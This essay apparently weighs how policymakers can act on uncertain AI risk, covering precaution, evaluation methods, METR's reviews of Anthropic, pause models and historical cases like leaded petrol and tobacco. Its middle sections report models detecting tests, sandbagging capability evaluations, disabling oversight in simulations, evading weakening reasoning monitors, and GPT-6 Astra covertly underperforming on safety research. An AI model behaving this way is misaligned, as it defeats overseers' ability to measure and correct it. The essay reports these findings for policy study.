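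A less extreme approach is to give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk justifies this precaution better than a dislike of unknown odds does. On that view, people could be just as cautious even if they agreed on the probabilities.

Robust choice means picking an option that does tolerably well under every credible model. One version measures how far each option falls short of the best option under each model, then picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. The limit is the best option when the probability is 2% or 20%, and at 0.1% it is 9.2 units worse than having no rule. Its largest shortfall is therefore 9.2, compared with 150 for no rule and 149 for the ban, so this method favors the limit by a wide margin.

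People may also disagree about how well a rule works. Suppose legislators add a fourth model, in which the chance of danger is 20% but the limit prevents only 100 units of harm. The limit's largest shortfall rises to 40, still far below those of the other options. Legislators don't need to agree on weights, as they would with averaging, but they still have to agree on which models are credible.

Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies resemble robust choices, but they require a policy to help even if the risk is negligible, which is a much stricter condition. The deployment limit fails it because the limit loses more than it saves when the risk is 0.1%. Fire insurance would also fail it for a house that almost certainly won't burn down. Accepting a small loss if a danger turns out not to exist is often worthwhile in exchange for protection if it does.

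### Does precaution forbid everything?

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn this kind of caution into law. Governments adopted an influential version as Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Where damage could be serious or irreversible, it forbids governments to postpone cost-effective environmental protection just because the science is not fully certain.

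This wording rules out one argument for delay but leaves open how much evidence is enough and which measures to take. Someone could accept it and still oppose a rule on AI because the evidence is very weak or the rule costs too much. Stronger versions require precautions against any serious and scientifically plausible threat.

Sunstein objects in *The Paralyzing Principle* that there are risks on all sides, so a principle applied to all of them would end up "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all." For example, releasing a powerful AI model might help someone make a weapon, while withholding it might delay a medicine or leave software flaws undiscovered. A rule against all serious risks would prohibit both choices.

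Raising the amount of evidence needed to trigger the principle does not solve this problem. Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that evidence of the precaution's own harms may pass the same threshold, and the principle would then recommend both for and against the precaution. Steel's solution relies on proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat.

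Pointing out that there are milder measures than a ban is not enough, because these can also have serious side effects. Steel therefore splits proportionality into two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution does not also forbid it. Efficiency requires choosing, from the precautions that pass this test, the one that does the least damage.

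Suppose the principle applies to credible threats of mass death. It does not forbid the deployment limit if the limit only costs developers money. But if equally credible evidence suggests that a ban would move development to a country with weaker safeguards and cause mass death there, the principle both supports and forbids the ban. Supporters would then have to find another measure or require stronger evidence for both claims.

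This is a good answer to Sunstein's charge of paralysis, because a principle with these limits can recommend a course of action. The choice still requires judgment, since the deployment limit leaves 200 units of possible harm that the ban would prevent, and people can disagree about whether avoiding the ban justifies accepting that risk.

### Tiny, invented and inflated probabilities

Calculations of expected harm have the opposite weakness, because a large enough harm can make up for any low probability. Philosophers illustrate this with Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and promises to use magic to repay you with a fortune. If you think the chance is too small, the stranger can promise more. Someone who always maximises expected value, and who sets no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, may have to hand over the wallet.

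People can invent a danger to support any policy. One person can imagine an AI model that destroys the world because nobody banned it, and another can imagine a plague that kills everyone because a ban prevented AI from finding the cure. Without evidence that one story is more plausible than the other, neither should affect the decision.

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman described a related problem with fat-tailed risks, where the probability of an extreme outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. If a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely, each tenfold increase in the size of the loss adds the same amount to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit. If it is a hundredth as likely, each increase adds a tenth as much as the last, and the total stays finite.

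Weitzman showed that when data about a complex system are limited, the probability of a loss can shrink so slowly as its size increases that the expected loss is infinite, if harm grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis then either breaks down or gives a result that depends almost entirely on where the analyst cuts off the worst outcomes.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this result requires both assumptions. People do not treat every tiny chance of ruin as infinitely important, or they would spend nearly everything they have on preventing asteroid strikes. Once someone puts a finite value on the worst outcome, the result is no longer infinite. Weitzman's warning is still useful because the recommendation may then depend heavily on that value. Analysts should therefore state the value they used and show how the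 recommendation changes with other values.

A 1% chance that AI kills eight billion people is large enough to matter. It means an expected 80 million deaths, without counting future generations, and people wear seat belts to guard against chances much smaller than 1%. Anyone who objects to such an estimate therefore has to argue that it lacks support. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this, but they also warn about people who treat the loss of all future lives as an almost unlimited harm.

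Evidence about the past does not fully protect against these mistakes, since it leaves out disasters that nobody has experienced or imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes. A separate team of insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision makers would combine the results, and the teams would keep repeating the process.

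The separation matters because people who have spent weeks writing a frightening story may find it too believable. Detail can also limit exaggeration. "AI causes a catastrophe" is hard to check, but a scenario that specifies the attacker, the materials and the failed safeguards gives underwriters several claims they can question. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to reduce both complacency and overreaction.

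Carpenter and colleagues point to an American terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The exercise shows that insurers can put a price on the damage from an event that has never happened. But it specifies the bomb, the place and the wind, and does not require insurers to estimate how likely such an attack is. The precedent therefore offers the least support for the hardest part of the proposal for AI, which is estimating the probability. They support that part with a mathematical model, but a trial with real underwriters would be a better test.

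### Study first or protection first?

Deep uncertainty favours protecting first when some credible estimates are above the break-even probability and the loss from protecting unnecessarily would be much smaller than the loss from failing to protect. The deployment limit meets this condition. It wastes about 9 units if the lowest estimate is right, while having no rule loses an extra 150 if the highest is right. The case for protecting first is stronger if the harm could arrive before the study ends or could not be undone.

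Studying first makes sense when a measure is expensive, the credible estimates do not yet support it, and research could change that before the danger arrives. In the example, a ban is not the best option under any of the three models as long as the limit works well. If a study showed that the limit prevents only 100 units of harm, the ban would become the best option at a probability of 20%, but not at 2%. Legislators should therefore find out how well the limit works before they consider a ban, and they can keep the limit in force in the meantime.

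If a ban and the lack of one could each cause a catastrophe, and no study can show in time which catastrophe is more likely, uncertainty favours neither option. Legislators then need another basis for choosing, such as which mistake would be easier to reverse, or a third option that avoids both dangers. A danger doesn't justify an expensive rule or an expensive study if the only evidence for it is that nobody has ruled it out.

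## What can research on AI risk settle, and how soon?

A call for research is easier to defend if it names a question that a study can answer in time. The main disputes are about what a current model can do, how much it helps an unskilled attacker, how it behaves when the stakes are real, what future models will do, and how society will adapt. Researchers have methods for studying all five, but the answers become less certain in roughly that order.

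### What can a present model do?

Testers set a model a task, such as finding a flaw in a program, and check whether it succeeds. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute draws on the institute's tests of more than 30 leading systems. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster.

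Such tests are better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out. A success is strong evidence that the model can do the task, because the testers have watched it do so. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or extra tools.

Testers also run out of hard tasks. Once a model solves nearly all of them, its score can't show how much more it can do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, notes that this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can do AI research.

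Small design choices can also affect test results. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that results can change with the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question. Realistic tests can themselves be risky. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that gave models internet access.

### How much does it help a novice?

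A model that answers hard biology questions may still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Researchers run randomised trials to test whether it helps, assigning people at random to use either an AI model or only the internet.

Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a study in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

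The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make beginners ten times as likely to succeed at such tasks. But only nine people finished the whole sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling in the chance of success. It also provides little evidence about what a group with a year to practise could do.

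Newer models may help more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply to a critic that the company has strong biological safeguards partly because of "concerning results" in trials of this kind. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei gave no figures in the reply, so an outsider can't tell whether those results contradict the earlier trial or just reflect better models.

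### How does it behave when it matters?

An AI system can have a dangerous ability and never use it, so researchers study its tendencies in simulations, like the ones in which models disabled their oversight. The main weakness is that the model may detect that the situation isn't real.

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that its models may make this distinction more consistently than researchers believe. A model could then behave well only when it detects a test, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The trend has continued since. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the stronger of its two November models showed more signs of recognising tests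 than its predecessor.

A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Suppose a test catches 80% of the misaligned models that don't recognise it. If half of all misaligned models recognise the test and behave well, it catches only 40% of them. In the earlier example, that drop made a useful test worthless. Researchers can make their tests more realistic, but they have no perfect way to measure whether a model mistook a test for real use.

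Another method is to have a second AI model check the reasoning that many models write out before they act for signs of misbehaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK institute's finding that many of the properties that help such monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Visible reasoning can still expose a problem, but reasoning that looks harmless is becoming weaker evidence that no problem exists.

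Researchers can also try to explain what the calculations inside a neural network do, which is called interpretability. If they succeeded completely, they could check a model's aims directly, and its good behaviour in tests would matter much less. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team turned away from the goal of a complete explanation. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this goal has proved difficult, and that the team will concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months.

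The team has made progress on translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The change of priorities is a reasonable response to a short deadline, but it means that people who want to wait for a full explanation of how these models work may wait a very long time.

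### What METR made of Anthropic's evidence

Companies combine all these methods when they assess their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment in its models as "low". Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across many situations. It listed several ways this could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than the company believed, or their tendencies might change suddenly as they grew.

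Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk from the models it had in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or training.

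The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions.

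If Anthropic's methods would have produced a verdict of "low" whether the risk was low or high, the verdict is very weak evidence. METR's agreement is still informative because it is based separately on what the models could not do. But that evidence gets weaker as models become more capable, so the same reviewers could examine the same kind of report a year later and reach the opposite conclusion.

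### What will future models do?

Researchers cannot test a model before it exists, so they extrapolate from past trends and look for anything that might change those trends. The most important possible change is AI that speeds up AI research, because each model would then help build the next one sooner.

METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic, with access to internal test scores, training data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Luisa Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess for the overall pace was about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and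 that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

Anthropic had set a threshold for stronger security and monitoring, which would be crossed when its AI sped up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August the company said that its models had not reached it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. Even for October, METR's range for the pace of progress runs from well below double to well above it. After eleven weeks of unusually good access, METR could not say for certain whether the pace had doubled.

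The public sees even less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Trends in test scores can also underestimate progress. Extending the trend from before October 2025 would have predicted only about half the progress that Anthropic then made in a year. And knowing how capable a model will be does little to predict how it will use its abilities.

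### Would new findings bring the two sides together?

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find the source of their dispute. For eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI exchanged arguments with 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters.

By the end the groups could describe each other's views, but neither had moved far, and their estimates still stood at 20% and 0.12%.

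The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They focused on those that would have an answer by 2030, and estimated how likely each answer was and what they would believe after learning it. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the groups by about 5%, or roughly 1.2 percentage points.

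This figure is an average across the possible answers, so a surprising answer could have a larger effect. People may also be bad at predicting what would persuade them, and there were only 22 participants. But the result fits what else the groups said. They disagreed mainly about the longer term, including how quickly AI would become powerful and how well people would respond. When the institute asked about a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups' medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

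The institute's 2026 panel, which had different participants, gives more reason to expect near-term evidence to matter. The median expert's estimate for 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, so at least these experts would probably revise their estimates a lot by 2030. The panel did not show that people who disagree would end up agreeing, since they could be revising from different starting points.

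A legislator can decide on a policy once people's differing estimates of the risk fall on the same side of the break-even probability, the point at which the policy becomes worth adopting. Research can therefore settle a decision even if it leaves most of the gap between those estimates in place, so waiting for the gap to close would be a mistake.

### How will society adapt?

The damage from a new AI ability depends on how people respond to it. For example, companies may fix flaws in their software before attackers find them, or leave them unfixed. Researchers can study these responses by counting incidents, surveying organisations and comparing places that adopt a technology at different times, but they can't do most of this until the technology is in use.

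According to ITPro, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The increase is worrying, but better detection could again explain part of it, and the count does not show how many attacks the same technology helped prevent.

Staged releases offer a little more control. Amodei wrote in the same reply that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but gave them only to selected partners, for defensive work, until their general release in June. He believes that many companies secured their systems as a result. This is plausible, given how many security bugs Firefox's makers fixed in April with help from such models. But nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the models at once, and the account comes from the company that made the decision. A researcher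 could get better evidence by comparing how quickly partners and similar non-partners repaired their systems.

### Why the available evidence is skewed

Nobody chose the existing studies to give a balanced picture of the risks, which is a separate problem from the weaknesses in their methods. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives six reasons why a government that relies only on existing evidence will neglect certain dangers.

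- Companies disclose selectively. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.
- Some harms are hard to measure. Researchers can easily spot a model's openly prejudiced remarks, while subtler bias often survives attempts to train it away. Many benchmarks that claim to measure harmlessness turn out mostly to measure general ability.
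- Unprecedented harms leave no record. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it, and the successes made engineers less attentive to warnings.
- Researchers resemble each other. Most AI research comes from a few countries, so it tends to overlook problems elsewhere, such as discrimination by caste in India.
- The field values performance. An analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that they emphasised how well systems worked far more than users' rights or ethical principles.
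- Industry is closely involved in the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023, and many academics have taken money or jobs from large technology companies.

Of these reasons, the lack of precedent and the companies' control over information matter a great deal for catastrophic risk. The narrow background of researchers probably matters more for discrimination.

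The available evidence can also overstate the risk. Researchers who fear a loss of control try to provoke bad behaviour in their experiments, and a dramatic failure attracts more attention than a model that followed its instructions. A company may also want people to think its models are dangerously powerful. Readers who know only that evidence is missing should usually widen their range of estimates in both directions.

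Selective disclosure can justify changing the estimate itself. Companies usually have a reason to publish a test that found nothing alarming, so a company's silence about a test it has run is some evidence that the result was bad. That evidence is weak if the company has another good reason to stay silent, such as Anthropic's wish to keep research methods from its competitors. Outsiders cannot check whether that wish accounts for every redaction.

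### Can the studies keep up?

The novice trial started in June 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. If models' ability doubles every eight months, as it did for hacking tasks at the slower of the two rates, it doubles during such a study. If it doubles every five months, it roughly triples in that time. Biology skill may not grow at the same rate as hacking skill, but readers of such a trial always have to consider what its results imply for models it didn't test.

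Reviews of company reports also lag behind the companies' newest models. METR's October and November reviews covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July. By early November, Anthropic had finished training two newer ones, according to The Indian Express. METR's 11-week study of the pace of research was much more current because METR already had access to the company's data while the changes were happening.

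Researchers can test each new model sooner if they have already recruited participants, chosen the tasks and defined success. Using a smaller group or an easier task also saves time but loses some accuracy. Even so, a rough answer about a current model may be more useful to a legislator than a precise answer about an old one.

Some findings also remain useful after the models they came from are replaced. The success rate of novices with only the internet changes slowly, and so do the steps at which most novices fail. Knowing those steps helps researchers judge whether the next model removes the obstacle. A third example is how often a safety test misses a fault. Researchers can measure this by deliberately training a model to misbehave, giving it to testers who don't know what is wrong with it, and seeing whether they find out. Legislators need this error rate to interpret a clean result,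 though a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

### When does extra time make AI safer?

If studies cannot keep up with AI development, the obvious remedy seems to be slowing it down. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan examines when this would work. His answer depends on how much each month of safety research reduces the danger from later models.

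The risk model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. The catastrophe it considers is an irreversible loss of control. Part of the danger comes from running an AI system, and builds up with every month of use. The rest comes from each advance to a stronger system, and is the same whether the advance is fast or slow. Slower development alone therefore does not reduce the danger, because it adds months of exposure and leaves the risk from each advance unchanged. A delay helps only if researchers use it to learn things that make all later systems safer.

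Gan adds up the monthly danger over the whole period to get a total, H. The chance of catastrophe is then:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

At full speed the chance of catastrophe is 75%, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39. In the scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of later danger. A 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing as usual, cuts the later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. Running the existing models during the pause adds little danger because they are still fairly weak. The pause therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe to 40%.

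The table applies Gan's formula for that pause to other levels of productivity, with the risk at full speed held at 75%.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Half the scenario's level | 57% |
| The scenario's level | 40% |
| Twice the scenario's level | 17% |

If safety research achieves nothing, the pause makes matters slightly worse. Whether a year of delay is a great success or a waste therefore depends on how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured.

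Gan also describes a more ambitious plan, which lowers the risk to 8%. For the first year, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the original development schedule, one year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, it can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety research. Customers get no service until the 30-month period ends. Over five years, they lose 13% of the value of the service.

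The 8% figure is based on safety research being only 69% as productive as in the main scenario. The 75% figure for full speed is based on the scenario's normal productivity, and would be higher at 69%. So the comparison, if anything, understates the plan's benefit.

If safety research is less than 57% as productive as in Gan's scenario, no plan works, even one that devotes all computing power to safety for the whole 30-month schedule. Gan limits the monthly risk and allows development to fall at most a year behind, since a rival might otherwise catch up. To stay within the risk limit, researchers have to halve the danger from the final model almost six times. At the scenario's productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months, or 57% of the schedule.

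These results depend on assumed inputs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied the 75% risk, the 18 months that development takes at full speed and the year of permissible delay. It also judged that a strict safety regime could reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive research would have to be to achieve that reduction, so the 8.3% a month is derived from a guess about the outcome. He chose other inputs for illustration, such as computing power doubling every six months.

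The reasoning still holds if the starting risk is lower than 75%, a figure many people would reject, because the other risks in the model fall in proportion. If the risk at full speed were 25%, the ambitious plan would reduce it to a little under 2%. Productivity matters more than the starting risk. The model also assumes that the developer follows the plan and that the danger ends with the period it covers, and both assumptions make the plan look better.

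More safety research does not always require a delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a developer that takes the extra computing power for safety research from its customers and keeps capability research on schedule. In that scenario the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. People who oppose any slowdown could support this, although customers would have less computing power.

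Developers hope that AI will make safety research much more productive, but there is some evidence for caution. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, cites an experiment in which OpenAI gave its model GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks. The model met about 16% of the hidden criteria when the task appeared to be about improving AI's capabilities, but only about 10% when it appeared to be about safety. Marcus Williams, commenting on the result, saw no evidence that the model was doing this strategically. He thought it might have found the safety tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse them openly. Whatever the reason, a model that helps more with capabilities than with safety makes it harder for safety research to keep up.

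Someone who wants AI development to wait for research should therefore say what the researchers are likely to achieve during the delay. A goal such as "halve the rate at which our tests miss deliberately misaligned models within twelve months" is specific enough to judge, whereas "understand AI within twelve months" is not. With the specific goal, people can check progress after three months, when there is still time to extend the delay, end it or move the researchers to something more promising.

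## How have earlier calls for more research turned out?

Governments have rarely set such specific goals when putting off decisions about suspected dangers. Some of those delays did great harm, while one short pause worked well. Governments have also acted before they had proof, once successfully and once against an epidemic that never came. The table compares six disputes.

| Dispute | What people knew | Study proposed | Interim measure | Cost of waiting or acting |
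|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Lead builds up in the body; factory workers had died | An eight-month inquiry, then long-term monitoring | No sales during the inquiry, then general use | Decades of exposure to lead |
| Tobacco, 1954 | Several studies linked smoking to lung cancer | Industry-funded research with no end date | Unrestricted sales | Many early deaths, number unknown |
| Acid rain, 1980 | Pollution was making some lakes acidic | A ten-year government programme | No new limits aimed at acid rain | About $500 million and ten more years of pollution |
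| Genetic engineering, 1974 | No known harm, but plausible ways to cause it | A conference, then experiments on the risks | A pause on some experiments, then safety rules | Slower research |
| Swine flu, 1976 | A new virus had infected soldiers and killed one | None that could delay the decision | Mass vaccination | Over $200 million and several hundred cases of nerve disease |
| Ozone layer, 1987 | A well-supported theory and an unexplained hole over Antarctica | Regular scientific reviews | A freeze on the suspect chemicals, then a 50% cut | The price of switching to substitutes |

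### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors wanted an additive to stop petrol from igniting too early in a new engine, and its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, chose a lead compound. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, recount that a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 about lead dust on busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked the company about this, Midgley admitted that the company had no experimental data, but still predicted that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

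General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test the additive on animals. The agreement let the manufacturer comment on draft reports and required its approval of them. In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey plant died of lead poisoning. The day after the fifth death, the bureau published a report that found no risk to the public. Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that the bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time. *'Gift of God'*, a history of the dispute, describes pressure on officials and scientists to play down the danger.

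The manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General appointed seven experts to investigate. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, found "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided the fuel was properly regulated. They warned that they had studied only a few people for a short time, and that longer use might show that even small amounts of stored lead caused chronic disease. They wanted the government to continue the investigation with public money.

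This was a defensible conclusion from limited evidence, and the experts had asked for the right follow-up. But sales resumed in 1926, and for several decades almost all the research came from the industry or from scientists it paid. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) describes Kehoe as the lead industry's designated spokesman. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times as much lead as before the industrial revolution.

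By the mid-1970s, leaded petrol was releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in both the United States and Europe. Lead damages children's brains, mostly permanently, and the amount in their blood fell quickly once governments began to phase out the fuel. The rule in the Ethyl court case was part of that phase-out. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, challenges from scientists, courts and regulators had no influence for fifty years. The United States did not completely ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

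A longer suspension in 1925 might have ended with the same verdict, because researchers could not yet measure small effects on children's intelligence. But Howell and colleagues thought their methods were exact enough to track what happened as more people used leaded gasoline. A public agency that tracked this might have noticed lead building up decades earlier.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, saw that no agency had the power to do this. At a 1925 conference, he pointed out that the Surgeon General could not forbid the fuel, or even spend public money investigating it, without a special act of Congress. He wanted a law to change that. He had also told the Bureau of Mines that nobody should introduce the additive widely without "absolute proof" that it was safe, which no study could have provided.

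### Tobacco

In the 1930s, it was reasonable to ask for more research on smoking. According to *Written Direct*, the historian Allan Brandt's testimony in the US government's lawsuit against tobacco companies, Americans smoked about 49 cigarettes each in 1900 and more than 3,000 each in 1950. Lung cancer, once almost unknown, killed about 4,000 of them in 1935 and nearly three times as many a decade later. Many doctors suspected that cigarettes explained the rise, but others suspected cars, asphalt roads or better diagnosis.

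Studies published in 1950 answered much of the question. The surgeon Evarts Graham, a heavy smoker who doubted that smoking caused lung cancer, and the medical student Ernst Wynder collected data on 684 patients with the disease and concluded that long, heavy smoking was at least one important cause of its rise. In Britain, Richard Doll and Bradford Hill compared almost 650 lung cancer patients with people who did not have the disease, and also concluded that smoking was a cause.

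In January 1954, the leading American cigarette companies said in an advertisement in 448 newspapers that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and promised money for research. The committee they set up mostly funded work that had little to do with smoking. Its scientific chairman testified in 1960 that it had not studied tobacco smoke. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists it funded said their research concerned smoking and health.

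Some of the companies' own scientists had already accepted that smoking was probably dangerous. In 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and wrote that clinical studies tended to confirm the link with lung cancer. In a 1972 internal memo, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described the strategy of the previous 20 years. The strategy included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and encouraging research as the only way to settle the matter.

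Lawyers suing the tobacco companies selected many of the documents that historians now rely on, so the collection may make the industry look more united than it was. Some executives probably did doubt the evidence in 1953, but the 1972 memo is much harder to explain as honest doubt. Brandt (2012) argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* that the industry created a scientific controversy that undercut both public health work and regulation. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts that a 1998 legal settlement dissolved three of the industry's research bodies.

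Nobody knows how many people died because of the delay. According to HHS, the US health department, smoking killed 20 million Americans in the 50 years after the Surgeon General officially warned the public in 1964. Many of them would have smoked even if the warning had come earlier. But if an earlier warning had prevented 1% of those deaths, it would have saved 200,000 lives.

Congress first required a warning on cigarette packets in 1965. A warning would have cost little in 1954, when only 41% of Americans told pollsters that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. The studies from 1950 were already strong enough to justify one, even if a stricter measure was still debatable.

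### Acid rain

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, mostly from burning coal and oil, react with water in the air. In 1979 President Carter recommended a ten-year programme of research on acid rain, and Congress authorised it the next year, according to the National Academies.

The programme cost about $500 million. *No Pap* (1990), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reported that the programme's results contradicted both sides. Industrial pollution had caused most of the acidification of lakes and streams in the eastern United States, which companies had denied. But only 4% of the lakes in the sample were acidic, and researchers found no evidence of damage to crops.

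These results had little visible effect on the law. Early in 1990, the programme's former research director, Kulp, wrote that Congress was already debating several bills that would roughly halve sulphur dioxide emissions from coal-burning plants within about a decade, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. President Bush signed the law that November. The final version of the programme's main report for policymakers came out in 1991, with important gaps in its comparison of costs and benefits.

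The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* is more positive and treats the 1990 law as the programme's legacy. Legislators did have earlier findings from the programme, which may have helped them agree. But a study meant to guide a decision has to produce its main comparison of the options before the vote.

Delaying a cut of 10 million tons a year by ten years adds about 100 million tons of pollution. The research programme was only partly responsible for the delay, since coal-producing states also opposed controls. The White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health* later reported that the controls had far exceeded their targets at a fraction of the predicted cost. Much of the benefit came from people breathing cleaner air, although the research programme had concentrated on lakes, forests and crops.

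The wait may have led to a better law. The 1990 act let power companies trade emission permits, so the cuts happened where they were cheapest. A law passed in 1980 might well have cost more for the same reduction.

### The ozone layer

Midgley, who had put lead in petrol, also invented CFCs, which manufacturers later used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear warning about them to 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them down and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer.

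The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s. Manufacturers already had substitutes, so the ban was fairly cheap. The US National Academy of Sciences revised its forecast of the eventual loss of ozone from about 7% in 1976 to more than 16% in 1979, and then to 2–4% in 1984. In March 1985, governments signed a convention that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, which no model had predicted.

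When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, chemists knew that chlorine destroys ozone and that CFCs were accumulating in the air. They still disagreed about whether chlorine, winds or the solar cycle had caused the hole over Antarctica. They also had no firm proof that CFCs had reduced ozone worldwide, let alone harmed anyone's health. The negotiators based the treaty on forecasts of gradual ozone loss rather than on the hole.

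The treaty required industrialised countries to freeze their production and use of CFCs, then halve both by the end of the 1990s. It also required regular reviews of the science. Within weeks of the signing, researchers who had flown into the ozone hole reported strong evidence that chlorine was responsible. In 1990, governments agreed that industrialised countries would stop making CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

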